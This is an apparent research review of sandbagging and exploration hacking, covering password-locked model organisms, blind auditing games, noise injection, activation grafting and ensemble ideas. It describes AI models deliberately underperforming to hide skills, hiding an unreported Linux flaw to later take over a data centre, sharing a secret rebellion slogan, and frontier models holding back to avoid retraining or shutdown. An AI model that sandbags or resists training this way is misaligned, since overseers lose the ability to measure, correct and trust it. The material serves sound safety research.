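Their example is an unreported flaw in the Linux operating system. A model discovers it during pre-training, while learning from the system's source code. Later, developers train the model to break into a Linux machine and reward it only when it gets in. The model may prefer to keep the flaw secret, for instance to use it some day to take control of the data centre where it runs. If it reasons this way reliably, it never mentions the flaw. Every attempt that needed the flaw then fails and earns no reward, so the training does effectively nothing.

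A commenter on Carlsmith's post offered a similar case as a counterexample to his hypothesis. Suppose a model has a secret slogan for an AI rebellion, which it uses only when it thinks the time is right for AI systems to cause a catastrophe together. Any copy that reads the slogan passes it on to other copies and starts to behave very badly. Getting the model to reveal the slogan is a checkable task, because evaluators can train one copy to write harmless-looking messages and reward it whenever a message makes another copy misbehave. But if the copy writing the messages gives the slogan a negligible probability, the training will never find it.

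Searching at random wouldn't help here. A slogan of six words from a list of 10,000 would have 10²⁴ possibilities, and getting five of the six words right would probably produce no reaction at all. People couldn't demonstrate it either, and the model could be very confident of that. The commenter didn't know whether to call this sandbagging or a hard search that the model declines to help with, or whether real models would have such a slogan. Carlsmith's hypothesis allows for rare exceptions, so the example doesn't refute it. But it shows that an exception might be a task that depends on one specific piece of information that the model has and the evaluators lack. The Linux flaw fits this description too.

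The second condition concerns randomness, which trainers can control. Raising a setting called temperature makes the probabilities of the possible next tokens more equal. With two possible tokens, doubling the temperature from its normal value of 1 turns odds of one in a million into odds of one in a thousand. If a success differs from a failure by only that token, the trainers will soon see a success. If success takes a long and exact series of steps, the added randomness also disrupts the other steps. Razin and colleagues tried higher temperatures on a dataset of questions about stories, where reinforcement learning had made little progress. The average reward in training was about 0.10 at the normal temperature and fell to 0.04 at a temperature of 2.5. They had expected this because there are so many possible texts that random changes seldom lead towards a better one.

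### Success by accident

Reinforcement learning works much better against sandbagging when the model can't tell which of its attempts will succeed. Suppose developers reward a model for making a program run faster, but the model tries to underperform. If nobody can predict which of several plausible changes will speed the program up, the model can't be sure of avoiding the good ones. Some attempts it meant to be mediocre will succeed, and training will reinforce them. Shlegeris and Stastny are not very worried about models that try to avoid learning a new skill, because a model without the skill doesn't know enough to avoid learning it.

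The model's attempts have to vary. If ten approaches look equally plausible and the model only ever uses one, training can't show which is best. This could hold back a model that is supposed to learn something new, but it doesn't help a model hide a skill it already has, because such a model knows which approach works.

Training is also more likely to elicit good attempts by accident when they resemble bad ones. It adjusts weights that many outputs share, so making one answer more likely usually makes similar answers more likely too. Shlegeris and Stastny point out that if a mediocre action is close enough to the best one, rewarding the mediocre one may also raise the probability of the best. To prevent this, a sandbagging model would have to avoid many acceptable answers as well as the excellent ones, which would lower its scores further.

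Partial credit can give training something to reward when complete successes are too rare. Imagine a break-in with six stages, where the model has a 10% chance of getting through each stage it reaches. It completes all six in about one attempt out of a million. If the evaluators reward only complete break-ins, a group of 64 attempts will almost certainly all score zero, and GRPO will learn nothing from them. If the evaluators give a point for each completed stage, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of the 64 attempts gets past the first stage. The attempts then have different scores, so training can make the better ones more likely. As the model becomes reliable at the first stage, it reaches the second more often, and training can then improve its performance there.

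But evaluators can give partial credit only if they know something about how the task is done. For the blue banana, they see only the screen, which stays blank whether a hack nearly succeeds or gets nowhere. The slogan has no stages to reward. Even when a task does have stages, a model that knows the whole method could fail at the first one every time, or earn the early points by a route that never leads to full success.

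Even a model that knows what to avoid has to avoid it very reliably. If it slips once in 10,000 attempts on average, its chance of getting through 100,000 attempts without a slip is about 0.005%. A single slip makes the next one more likely, though it does not end the sandbagging. In the two-answer example, one rewarded success multiplies the odds of another by about seven. A model that starts with a one-in-a-million chance of success needs, on average, a million attempts for its first success, about 135,000 more for its second and about 18,000 more for its third.

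One slip may also affect other tasks, though this is less certain. In Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)*, Ryan Greenblatt suggests that training a model on one success it was trying to avoid might also make it more willing to show others. Those successes would then earn rewards and weaken the sandbagging further, so a few mistakes could set off a cascade. To prevent this, the model would have to give up some behaviours to training while still holding back others, which Greenblatt thinks might be difficult to keep up. In experiments with password-locked models, reinforcement learning recovered the hidden skill in a reasonable number of attempts, but not an extremely small one, and he counts this as some evidence against a rapid cascade. He also doubts that those models understood they were sandbagging.

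### Telling exploration hacking from a hard search

Reinforcement learning often fails for ordinary reasons, such as a task so hard that a model doing its best never finds a method that works. The training software treats a model that can't find the Linux flaw the same way as one that won't use it. In both cases, every attempt in a group scores 0, so GRPO computes a multiplier of 0 for each attempt. The average reward stays flat, and as Jang and colleagues note, the run looks as if it had simply failed.

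Sandbagging can be even harder to detect when the model holds back only part of its ability. The reward then rises for a while and levels off below what the model could have reached. Ordinary training often ends this way too, when a model settles on a decent method and stops finding better ones.

The two cases differ in whether the model already has the ability. Jang and colleagues include this in their formal definition and suggest two signs that a model has the ability. It might succeed on a prompt with much the same meaning, as a password-locked model does when the prompt contains its password, or a small change to its weights might be enough to make it succeed. They present these signs as possible rules of thumb and invite better ones.

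Both signs are easier to use in an experiment than in a real evaluation. Researchers who built a sandbagging model know what it could do beforehand and which prompt brings the skill back. Evaluators of an unfamiliar model have to search a vast number of possible prompts. To look for a small change to the weights, they would normally fine-tune the model on a few correct answers, which they don't have for these tasks. If they find a prompt or a change that works, they have shown that the model had the ability or something close to it, but if they find nothing, the model may lack the ability or they may not have searched well enough.

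## Experiments that hide a model's ability and train it back

Researchers avoid this uncertainty when they study a model organism, a model deliberately trained to show a fault such as sandbagging. They can train a model to use a skill only when given a password, then measure how much of that skill further training recovers without the password.

Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger of Redwood Research, with two colleagues at the University of Cambridge, introduced this method in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They wanted to know when fine-tuning brings out a skill that a model has but doesn't show when given ordinary prompts. Few natural cases were known, so they created artificial ones.

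### Locking a skill behind a password

The researchers locked each model by fine-tuning it to reproduce a strong model's answer when a problem came with the password, and a much weaker model's answer when it didn't. The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. Most of the examples with weak answers contained a wrong password, such as a remark about swordfish or a list of chess moves, so the model learned to respond to that particular sentence rather than to any unusual text.

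The weak models often made no real attempt at the tasks, so the researchers first fine-tuned them to imitate the strong models, which taught them what an answer should look like without giving them much of the skill. This was meant to reflect a real evaluation, where people can usually write at least poor demonstrations that get a model to attempt the task.

| Task | Problems | Model with the hidden skill | Weak model it imitated | Source of good demonstrations |
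|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 |
| Code critiques | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Reference critiques by GPT-4 |
| Multiple choice | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Answer key |

For the critiques, GPT-4 introduced a bug into a working program and explained it. The locked model then had to write its own explanation of the bug, and software compared the meaning of the two explanations. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, a test that covers subjects from law to virology.

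The researchers used different problems for locking the models, retraining them and scoring them, so a retrained model could not raise its score by remembering answers. They treated the model's score with the password as the ceiling, and measured the success of elicitation by how much retraining closed the gap between the locked score and that ceiling.

### What demonstrations recovered

On tasks that required a long answer, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Fine-tuning on demonstrations from GPT-4 brought the models close to their full performance on programming and mathematics, even though the answers they had been trained to hide came from a different model.

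When the researchers trained the model on a single demonstration, they compared 256, 512 and 1,024 passes over it and reported the number of passes that gave the best average score on test problems. An evaluator copying this procedure would need only one written solution, but would also need a way to score the model on many other problems to decide when to stop training.

The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a model learns little from each one. A choice among four letters carries about two bits of information, and a model can memorise that the answer to one question is C without learning how to answer others. A whole program or derivation shows much more about what a good answer looks like, and is harder to memorise.

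On the code critiques, a few demonstrations helped a lot, but even hundreds did not bring the model to its ceiling. The researchers had trained the strong critic by reinforcement learning, and it wrote better critiques than a model trained to imitate the reference ones. The locked model came very close to the ceiling when they fine-tuned it on the strong critic's answers. Fine-tuning could therefore recover the skill, but the reference critiques were the wrong examples to use. Evaluators without the password would have seen the score level off as they added examples, and could easily have mistaken that level for the model's limit.

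Locked models trained on answers from a weaker model, Llama-7B, also fell short of their own ceilings, and more examples did not close the gap. They still did better than Llama-7B, probably because its mistakes were hard to imitate fully. The researchers also checked whether a model's score rose above its final level partway through training, which might have briefly shown evaluators the hidden skill. They found this only in mathematics, and the effect was small.

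The researchers argued that this shortfall weakens the conclusions people can draw from real evaluations that fine-tune a model on an older model's demonstrations. Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills this way in 2024, using demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. If the earlier version was worse at the task, fine-tuning might have left part of Claude 3's ability hidden.

### Training on one subject and testing on others

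Evaluators may have demonstrations for only some of the problems they care about. To test whether that is enough, the researchers fine-tuned locked models on 512 examples from one group of problems and measured their scores on the other groups. They grouped mathematics problems once by subject and once by difficulty, and multiple-choice questions into four broad areas, such as biology and law. In mathematics, training on one group worked as well as training on all of them. The multiple-choice results varied more by area but were usually about as good. In a model that was hiding its ability in both programming and mathematics, training on either one also improved the other.

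The researchers then gave each subject its own password, thinking this might keep the hidden skills separate. Training on one subject still recovered the others roughly as well. They suggested that giving true answers in general may be more prominent inside a model than giving true answers in biology. However, these locks were less effective. Compared with models that had a single password, these models did better without a password and worse with one, particularly when the groups were hard to tell apart, as with levels of difficulty.

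A lock that did not use a password was just as easy to remove. The researchers trained a model to solve mathematics problems well when they were written in English and badly when they were written in Spanish with the formulas in a different notation. That training included no good answers in the Spanish format, but further training on a few such answers was enough to make the model solve those problems well too.

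### Reinforcement learning from a weak start

The researchers also tried to recover the skills without good demonstrations, using only whether each answer was right or wrong. In their version of expert iteration, the model attempted 640 problems, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the 64 best attempts. They repeated this 50 times, for a total of 32,000 attempts. They also used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. In each of 12 rounds, the model wrote two answers to each of 1,100 problems, for a total of 26,400 answers.

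Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and code critiques. Results were worse on mathematics because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is very bad at mathematics, and so it seldom produced a correct answer for training to reinforce. The researchers also locked models to write random tokens from a fixed distribution. As they expected, reinforcement learning could not find good answers to reward in these models.

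Fine-tuning first on a few answers from Pythia-7B, which was better than Pythia-1B but still mediocre, often let reinforcement learning reach a high score in fewer steps. So demonstrations too weak to bring out the whole skill on their own could still produce enough successes for reinforcement learning to build on.

For programming, the researchers tried more detailed scoring, replacing the verdict with GPT-3.5's rating of how correct each solution looked. Training went somewhat faster at first, but performance eventually got worse because the highest-rated solutions were not always correct.

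In a post about the study, Roger and Greenblatt took the results as evidence that Carlsmith's hypothesis about checkable tasks is roughly right in practice for many tasks. They thought it was probably wrong in general, because reinforcement learning failed when the model started from extremely weak answers. In the successful runs, the locked models sometimes got a problem right because they copied weak models that had practised imitating good answers. Evaluators can't count on this advantage, since a model that was sandbagging on purpose might never get a problem right.

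### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

Prompting is the simplest form of elicitation, but a locked model can be quite unresponsive to it. In the password-locked study, every multiple-choice prompt contained a worked example with the correct answer, and the locked models had still learned to answer badly. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on password-locked models, including putting worked examples in the prompt, training the model to stop refusing requests, and fine-tuning it on demonstrations. According to Jang and colleagues' summary, the methods that involved fine-tuning were generally the most effective.

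*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested elicitation under harder conditions, because the people doing it did not know which models were sandbagging. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team had to work out which ones. Both sandbagging models were versions of Llama-3.3-70B that imitated the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. One, named Cedar, underperformed on many kinds of task. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises, and only when the prompt listed its tools in the usual format.

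At first, the investigators could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but could not train the models. They caught Oak but cleared Cedar, and were highly suspicious of all three honest models, so they classified only one of the five correctly. Prompting caused much of the trouble. They tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, including Bible verses, to see which models improved by a suspicious amount. Cedar improved less than some of the honest models did, and different honest models responded to different prompts, so a model known to be honest was of little use for comparison.

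### One demonstration in a blind test

In the next phase, Taylor and colleagues let the investigators train the models. For a given test, they fine-tuned the suspect model many times over on one transcript of a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude, solving a problem. This raised Cedar's performance above the level it reached with its password and convinced the investigators that it was sandbagging. They ran out of time to do the same for Oak on the hacking exercises. After the game, the researchers found that one demonstration would have raised Oak's score on those exercises by about 35 percentage points.

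Oak's password raised its score by only 13 points, so most of the improvement from training did not come from removing its sandbagging. The training example may have taught Oak something new, or brought out ability that Oak did not show even with its password. Honest models also improved with training. One gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, so the investigators continued to suspect it.

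Tic-tac-toe shows most clearly how training can raise a score without uncovering a hidden skill. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration. In most cases, training on one demonstration raised accuracy to nearly 100%, including for models that had never been sandbagging.

Training was better at removing sandbagging than at showing that a model had been sandbagging. That may be enough for an evaluator who only needs to know how well a model can perform, because training raises the score whether the model was sandbagging or had failed to show its full ability for another reason. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training for now. It would be less useful for establishing whether a model had deceived its developers, because even with the training results, the investigators classified only two of the five models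 correctly.

A single worked answer to a science question raised Cedar's score on the hacking exercises by 17 points, but training Oak on other tasks had almost no effect on its hacking score. This is consistent with the earlier results with separate passwords. The models in that study underperformed in every subject, so training on any one subject countered the general underperformance. Oak performed at full ability on most tasks, so examples from those tasks contained no sandbagging for training to correct.

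Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests also failed to bring out their hidden skills, although earlier studies, including one by Hofstätter and colleagues, had reported some success with it. Taylor and colleagues point out that the earlier studies often used requests much closer to the evaluation tasks. This fits the result with Oak and suggests that evaluators who suspect selective sandbagging need demonstrations of each task they are worried about.

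### Demonstrations where reinforcement learning had failed

Jang and colleagues built model organisms to resist reinforcement learning, and some did. The researchers then trained models of this kind on demonstrations, so their study directly compares the two forms of training.

In one experiment, a 14-billion-parameter model from the Qwen3 family answered multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology using a search tool. It underperformed only when a tag in the prompt marked the question as part of an evaluation. The researchers prepared 2,560 examples of good work, including the searches, and put the tag on a random half of them. After 10 steps of fine-tuning on these examples, the model's accuracy on tagged questions rose from 80% to 98%, the same as an ordinary version of the model after reinforcement learning. On a separate virology test, the sandbagging model returned to the original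 model's level within 60 steps.

The other experiment used programming problems. The examples came from a smaller, 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the researchers kept only those that scored well. A model with a weaker tendency to underperform recovered in about 80 training steps, and one with a stronger tendency recovered in about 100. Both then programmed as well as they did when they weren't sandbagging, and the training did not harm their performance on ordinary problems.

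Jang and colleagues describe these experiments as a "sense check". They expected demonstrations to work because a model can't avoid exploring an answer that someone else has written. They note that evaluators may have no complete examples of good work in the cases that matter most. They did not test training on easier tasks or on a weaker trusted model's answers, which they leave to future research.

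The programming experiment already partly does this, because its examples came from a smaller model. It also suggests that Llama-7B's answers may have worked less well in the password-locked study because they included many mistakes, whereas Jang and colleagues filtered theirs. The two studies used different models and problems, so the filtering may not be the whole explanation. If it is, evaluators who can check answers reliably could make their own demonstrations by collecting a weaker model's successes. They would still need a trusted model that sometimes succeeds, and in the blue banana case they have none.

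### What model organisms can show

These experiments can show that an elicitation method misses a skill the model has, as happened with fine-tuning on reference critiques. A method's success is weaker evidence that it would work on a model that sandbags for its own reasons, because the researchers trained the sandbagging in directly, using a narrow set of examples.

Password-locking may have made the hidden skills unusually easy to recover. A password-locked model has already been trained to give good answers to the kind of problem it later fails, so it only has to switch from one learned behaviour to another. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* describes the good answers as more "salient" than they might be in a realistic model. Another result suggests that the locks were fragile. On two of the four tasks, fine-tuning the locked models on a few more of the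 weak model's answers unexpectedly raised their scores slightly, although those answers were no better than the ones the locked models were already giving. The effect was too small to explain the main results.

To test how much the method of locking mattered, the researchers trained small models from scratch, each with 18 million parameters, to apply a series of simple functions to a row of four digits. Some learned the task first and received the lock afterwards, as in the main experiments. Others learned the good and the bad behaviour together from the beginning. The second group needed two to four times as many demonstrations to recover to the same extent, but the total was still small. A toy task can't establish whether the same holds for large models. If it does, evaluators would need more examples to overcome sandbagging that develops during pre-training, but they could still overcome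 it.

A model that understood what training was doing might resist more than the password-locked models in these experiments, which did not try to stop the effects of training on one subject from spreading to others. Roger and Greenblatt warn that a scheming model, meaning one that hides its aims from its developers, might influence how far those effects spread.

A real case might be easier in other ways. More capable models generally learn from fewer examples, so demonstrations might change them faster. A model that nobody had trained to sandbag might have to work out when and how to do it, and people could then read its reasoning. Cedar and Oak didn't need to reason about it, because their training had made underperforming automatic.

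Model organisms can't show whether a model would develop a motive to underperform on its own. Jang and colleagues looked for signs of such a motive in leading models that nobody had trained to underperform. They told each model that it was in training and that showing a high level of dangerous ability would lead to retraining or a shutdown. When the prompt said little more than this, most models answered honestly or held back because the questions seemed dangerous. When the prompt also supplied a plan for underperforming, accuracy fell by as much as 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and about 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

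In another version, 12 models had to find the information about their training in files. Another AI model judged that they underperformed to influence their training in 23.3% of trials when the files contained the most information, and in 17.9% when the files contained the least. The researchers conclude that these models could reason about resisting training but did not do so spontaneously. The 17.9% fits that conclusion rather poorly, although even those files described a situation designed to give the models a reason to hold back. None of these models was going through reinforcement learning, so the results don't show whether any of them could have kept underperforming during it.

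Roger and Greenblatt propose a stricter experiment called iterative malign initialization. A team playing the part of the sandbagging model would periodically retrain the model during reinforcement learning, so that the team, rather than chance, decided how each round of training affected its behaviour elsewhere. The retrained model would still have to do realistically well on whatever the latest round had rewarded. Roger and Greenblatt think strong assurances about reinforcement learning will require such a test, because there is a reasonable chance that their own results are considerably too optimistic about a scheming model. They are more confident about demonstrations. For tasks as narrow as a set of mathematics problems, they think 100 ideal examples would probably close 95% of the gap even in a scheming model, if its architecture resembled that of current language models.

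## What evaluators can do when they can check but not demonstrate

Evaluators who can recognise a successful break-in but can't produce one themselves need to see the model succeed only once. They then have a record of a method that works and can fine-tune the model on it. Researchers have proposed several ways to get a first success from a model that is avoiding one.

### Starting from weak demonstrations

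People who can't do a task well enough can often do it badly, or do an easier version. In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, Hubinger suggests fine-tuning the model on these weak examples and then using reinforcement learning to look for stronger ones. The examples only have to make success common enough for reinforcement learning to find. If they raise the chance of success per attempt from one in a million to one in a hundred, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts rises from 0.0064% to 47%.

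Some evidence suggests that this works. In the experiments with password-locked models, training first on a few mediocre answers often let reinforcement learning reach a high score in fewer steps. Ryd and colleagues used the same two stages and recovered most of a sandbagging model's performance in mathematics and science, but much less when the model could tell training from deployment.

The weak demonstrations have to be relevant to the task the model is avoiding. In the blue banana example, people could demonstrate break-ins on computers with well-known flaws. But if the target computer has only one flaw, and only the model knows about it, training on those demonstrations might not make the model any more likely to succeed. A sandbagging model could also learn to match the demonstrators and do no better.

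### Correcting parts of an attempt

Some attempts are too long or too strange for a person to write out in full. In notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt suggests that people could instead rate the separate parts of a model's attempt, or rewrite small pieces of it and train the model to imitate the changes.

In the six-stage break-in example, a model with a 10% chance at each stage succeeds about once in a million attempts. If people can correct its work on the first three stages until it passes them reliably, it needs luck only on the last three and succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. A group of 64 attempts then has about a 6% chance of containing a success.

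People can correct a step only if they know what a better one would look like, and in the blue banana case they don't. A model that knows the whole method can also accept every correction and then fail on purpose at the first stage nobody knows how to correct.

### When people can't write the model's reasoning

Greenblatt doubts that people could write the kind of long reasoning trace that some models produce before answering, and leaves open whether people could even edit one. Both would be harder if future models reasoned in lists of numbers instead of words. He thinks people might still be able to rate what such a model does, or train it to describe its intermediate conclusions.

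In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on answers with the reasoning left empty. They told the model in its system prompt (the instructions a developer places before a conversation) to fail olympiad mathematics problems and do everything else properly. They had no good olympiad solutions, so they trained it on answers to other tasks from gpt-4.1-nano, a weaker model they trusted.

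When the instruction to sandbag was present during both training and testing, fine-tuning on either programming solutions or chat answers in a pirate's voice recovered much of the model's hidden performance in mathematics. Neither worked when the instruction appeared only during testing. For that harder case, the researchers fine-tuned the model on requests for faulty programs answered with working ones, hoping to teach it to reject requests to sandbag, and its performance in mathematics recovered. It also recovered in a control where requests for comments in pirate language were answered with ordinary programs.

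The model recovered mainly because the training had made it worse at following its system prompt in general, including harmless instructions such as using the word "cat" three times. It therefore also stopped following the system prompt's order to fail at mathematics. A model that sandbags for its own reasons has no such order to ignore, so these recoveries are very weak evidence that the same training would work on it.

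The researchers also tried reinforcement learning on the model's reasoning, rewarding it according to how probable it made a good answer. This recovered nearly full performance when the good answers were olympiad solutions from a version of the same model that wasn't sandbagging, which evaluators would not normally have. The method failed with answers from gpt-4.1-nano.

### Pooling the attempts of several models

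Evaluators can also give the task to several different models and train all of them on the best attempt. One model's success then serves as a demonstration for the others. Greenblatt thinks this could make exploration hacking much harder, because each model controls only its own attempts.

A group of models can hide a skill only as well as its least careful member. Suppose four models share 100,000 attempts equally. If each succeeds only once in a billion attempts, the chance of seeing any success is about 0.01%. If one of them is less careful and succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is about 92%.

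To resist this, the models would have to agree on exactly which actions to avoid. After a mistake, training would change them all, and they would have to agree on a new set of actions to avoid. Greenblatt thinks this coordination would have to be very good and very reliable.

The method works only if at least one of the other models can do the task and has no motive to hide that it can. Models from the same developer may have learned the same things from similar data, and might choose to hide the same things without communicating. Models from other developers are more likely to differ, but they may not know about the flaw. Greenblatt proposes experiments on ensembles as future work, so the case for using ensembles is still theoretical.

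### Adding noise to the weights

Random changes to a model's weights usually make it worse. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) reasoned that in a sandbagging model, such changes might sometimes damage the sandbagging before they damage the skill. They added noise to the weights, in the form of random numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and measured the model's score. They raised the amount of noise in 100 small steps, repeated the series with five sets of random numbers, and divided the best score by the score without noise.

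This ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for models that were trying to do well, and ranged from about 1.2 to 10.3 for models prompted to fail. Two password-locked models also improved, one to 5 times its original score on mathematics problems and the other to about 3 times its original score on questions about hazardous knowledge.

These ratios can exaggerate how much skill came back. A model that deliberately gets 95% of four-option questions wrong scores 5%. If noise made it guess at random, it would score 25%, and the ratio would be 5 even though no skill had come back. This objection doesn't apply to the mathematics problems, where guessing seldom works.

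In their most realistic test, nobody told the model to underperform. Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, had to look through some files and answer a mathematics question. One file contained a developer's note warning that the model would not be deployed if it did too well. The model answered 66.6% of 30 problems correctly, and in some of its written reasoning it said it was failing on purpose. With the right noise, it answered all 30 correctly and no longer mentioned the note. The noise may have made it pay less attention to what it had read. If so, the result has the same weakness as the experiments with system prompts, since a model with its own motive to underperform would not depend on a note.

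Tice and colleagues called the pattern a reliable signal of sandbagging, but later results were less encouraging. Taylor and colleagues tried noise on Cedar and Oak after their auditing game. The best score with noise averaged 1.09 times the original on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 times on tasks where they were performing well, a difference too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagging model. Noise typically doubled the scores of models that had merely been told to sandbag, which suggests that the early results partly reflected how easy prompted sandbagging is to disrupt.

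Jang and colleagues found that moderate noise raised the performance their models were hiding, but larger amounts destroyed it. In a separate comparison on eleven password-locked models, noise recovered between 0% and 3% of the hidden performance. These studies used different models and locks, so an evaluator can't predict from them whether noise would work on an unfamiliar model.

Evaluators with a reliable check can use an unreliable method, such as adding noise to the model. If one noisy copy produces the blue banana, they can fine-tune the original on what that copy did, even if noise doesn't raise the average score or distinguish sandbagging from an honest failure. But noise easily damages the skill needed for a long, exact break-in, and Tice and colleagues expected weaker results on more fragile skills. Each trial would also require a full attempt at the task.

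### Changing the activations

Each layer of a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) change these activations while the model runs, without changing its weights.

They first run the model on the same questions in an honest state and in a sandbagging state. At each layer, they subtract the average sandbagging activations from the average honest ones, which gives a direction v of length 1. The quantity h·v measures how far a list of activations h extends in that direction. They then run the sandbagging model and replace h with

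h − (h·v)v + t\*v

where t\* is the average value of h·v in the honest state. The formula removes the sandbagging value, puts the honest value in its place, and leaves the rest of h unchanged. A search procedure picks the layers, up to five of them, where this brings the model's answers closest to its honest ones.

In one small model, the value was about −28 when the model was sandbagging and +68 when it was honest. The model's score stayed low until the researchers had moved the value about 61% of the way, to roughly +31, and then rose steeply. A push that stops short of this threshold has almost no effect, which may explain why Hofstätter and colleagues had little success with an earlier method that pushed activations in a chosen direction without setting them to the values they take when the model is honest.

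Le and colleagues tried grafting on five kinds of model organism. The last column gives the share of the gap between the sandbagging and honest scores that grafting closed.

| How the researchers made the model sandbag | Source of the honest activations | Gap closed by grafting |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt told it to answer wrongly | An honest prompt | 24–100% |
| Fine-tuning made it answer multiple-choice questions correctly only with a password | The password | 94–101% |
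| The same kind of lock, on programming tasks | The password | 92–105% on three programming models, 39% on a general one |
| Reinforcement learning made it fail when a cue suggested a test | The same task without the cue | 95–101% |
| A password lock strengthened by "circuit breaking" | The password | −11% |

On the eleven models with multiple-choice locks, fine-tuning on correct answers closed 90–103% of the gap. Grafting did about as well without any correct answers, which is the situation of evaluators who can check but not demonstrate.

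The method works poorly against circuit breaking, a form of retraining that pushes a model's activations away from their original values whenever the password is missing. The retraining does this at many layers in turn, so later layers undo a correction made at an earlier one. Fine-tuning also did badly, closing at most 19% of the gap. Because someone has to train the model to apply circuit breaking, it is a more obvious tool for a developer hiding a skill from outside evaluators than for a model acting alone.

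The honest activations are harder to obtain. The researchers had a password or a known cue for every model they built, but an evaluator facing a real sandbagger has neither. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't solve this, and suggest using a few honest answers obtained some other way or a separate reference model. But evaluators who can already get the model to do the target task honestly have learned most of what they wanted to know.

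Grafting would help most if honest activations from one task could restore performance on another. Two to five pairs of honest and sandbagging examples were usually enough, and a direction measured on school science questions also recovered hidden knowledge about hazardous biology. However, the researchers had trained those models to sandbag on both subjects. Oak underperformed only at hacking, so its activations on science questions would not differ between honesty and sandbagging. When the researchers estimated the direction from science questions without the password, they closed only about 28% of the gap on hazardous knowledge.

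Evaluators could also train another model to sandbag and apply the direction found in it to the model they are testing. When separately trained models had the same kind of lock, a direction from one closed 48–76% of the gap in another. A direction from a model prompted to sandbag closed almost none of the gap in a fine-tuned model. Evaluators would therefore need to imitate how the real sandbagging arose, which they probably wouldn't know.

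Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, made progress on circuit breaking but not on this problem. They propose that early layers encode an intention to sandbag and a later layer uses it to determine the answer, so a correction has to come between the two. Changing a single layer was enough in 28 of 33 runs on models without circuit breaking. For circuit-broken models, they stored the internal values that the password produces and inserted them at every layer, which restored full performance. The password's content mattered surprisingly little, but the method still assumes that the model has a password.

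### Whether one correction spreads

A single success matters more if training on it also weakens sandbagging on other tasks. Greenblatt thinks this effect could cascade. Each corrected failure would lead the model to try harder on other tasks, which would give training more successes to reward. Evaluators might then need only a few demonstrations and lucky successes to elicit even skills that nobody could demonstrate.

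Alternatively, training may change the model's behavior only on the kind of input it was trained on. A model corrected on one type of break-in might start reporting that type of flaw but still not report others.

Taylor and colleagues found that, for most of Cedar's tasks, training on one also raised its scores on others, though training on tic-tac-toe had little effect on the rest. Such gains don't always mean that sandbagging is disappearing. In an honest model, one programming example raised the score on a set of reasoning problems by 10 points, as much as one example from that set did.

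The lack of spread in Oak is weak evidence against a cascade, because a cascade starts with a corrected failure and Oak was deliberately failing only at hacking. A better test would take a model that sandbags on several unrelated tasks for separate reasons and correct it on one. The models with a separate password for each subject came closest to this, and corrections spread between subjects, but their locks were weak.

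Greenblatt looked for signs of a cascade in the password-locked experiments. If a few examples weaken a model's general tendency to underperform, a model trained on a few mediocre answers should briefly do better than one trained on many, because it has not yet learned to copy their mediocrity. He and his colleagues may have seen this effect, but it was small and inconsistent. They also tested whether a little training on mediocre answers made later reinforcement learning more effective. This training seemed to help, though he calls the results inconclusive.

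In the experiment he proposes, researchers would take a model that understands its situation and reliably avoids a certain type of action, train it on a few attempts that contain the action, and see what else changes. Until someone does this with a model that is hard to unlock, evaluators can't safely treat a correction on one task as evidence about another.

### What the model knows about human abilities

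To keep sandbagging, a model has to avoid it on tasks that evaluators can demonstrate. Hubinger argues that a model that can't distinguish those tasks from others can never determine when exploration hacking is safe. Evaluators who mix demonstrated tasks with tasks they can only check may therefore get honest effort on both.

Suppose a model sandbags on 200 tasks, and each task has an independent 2% chance of being one for which evaluators secretly have demonstrations. The chance that the model avoids all the demonstrated tasks is 0.98^200, or about 1.8%. The consequences of sandbagging on a demonstrated task depend on whether correcting the model there also corrects it on other kinds of tasks. If it doesn't, evaluators recover only a few of the hidden skills. If it does, a single correction could reveal nearly all of them.

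Evaluators can try to make the model misjudge which failures they can detect. In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt considers a model that reviews another model's work and withholds its best criticisms. People can insert flaws into the work and train the reviewer to report them. The reviewer might stay silent about a flaw because it thinks no person could have found it, even though a person put it there. Training would then correct the kind of silence that the reviewer had thought was safe.

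The uncertainty disappears when the task itself reveals what people know. A model that has found an unreported flaw in an operating system has good reason to think nobody can demonstrate how to use it, since people who knew about the flaw would probably have fixed it. In Hubinger's example, evaluators train a model to examine models' internals for signs of hidden goals. They have demonstrations that use other deceptive models and want to know whether this one will report deception in itself. Suppose it finds a form of deception like its own. If people could recognise that form, they would already have caught the model, so it can infer that they have no demonstration of it. It can then say nothing each time it finds that form, and the evaluators may conclude there was nothing to find.

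## Open-ended tasks where success cannot be checked reliably

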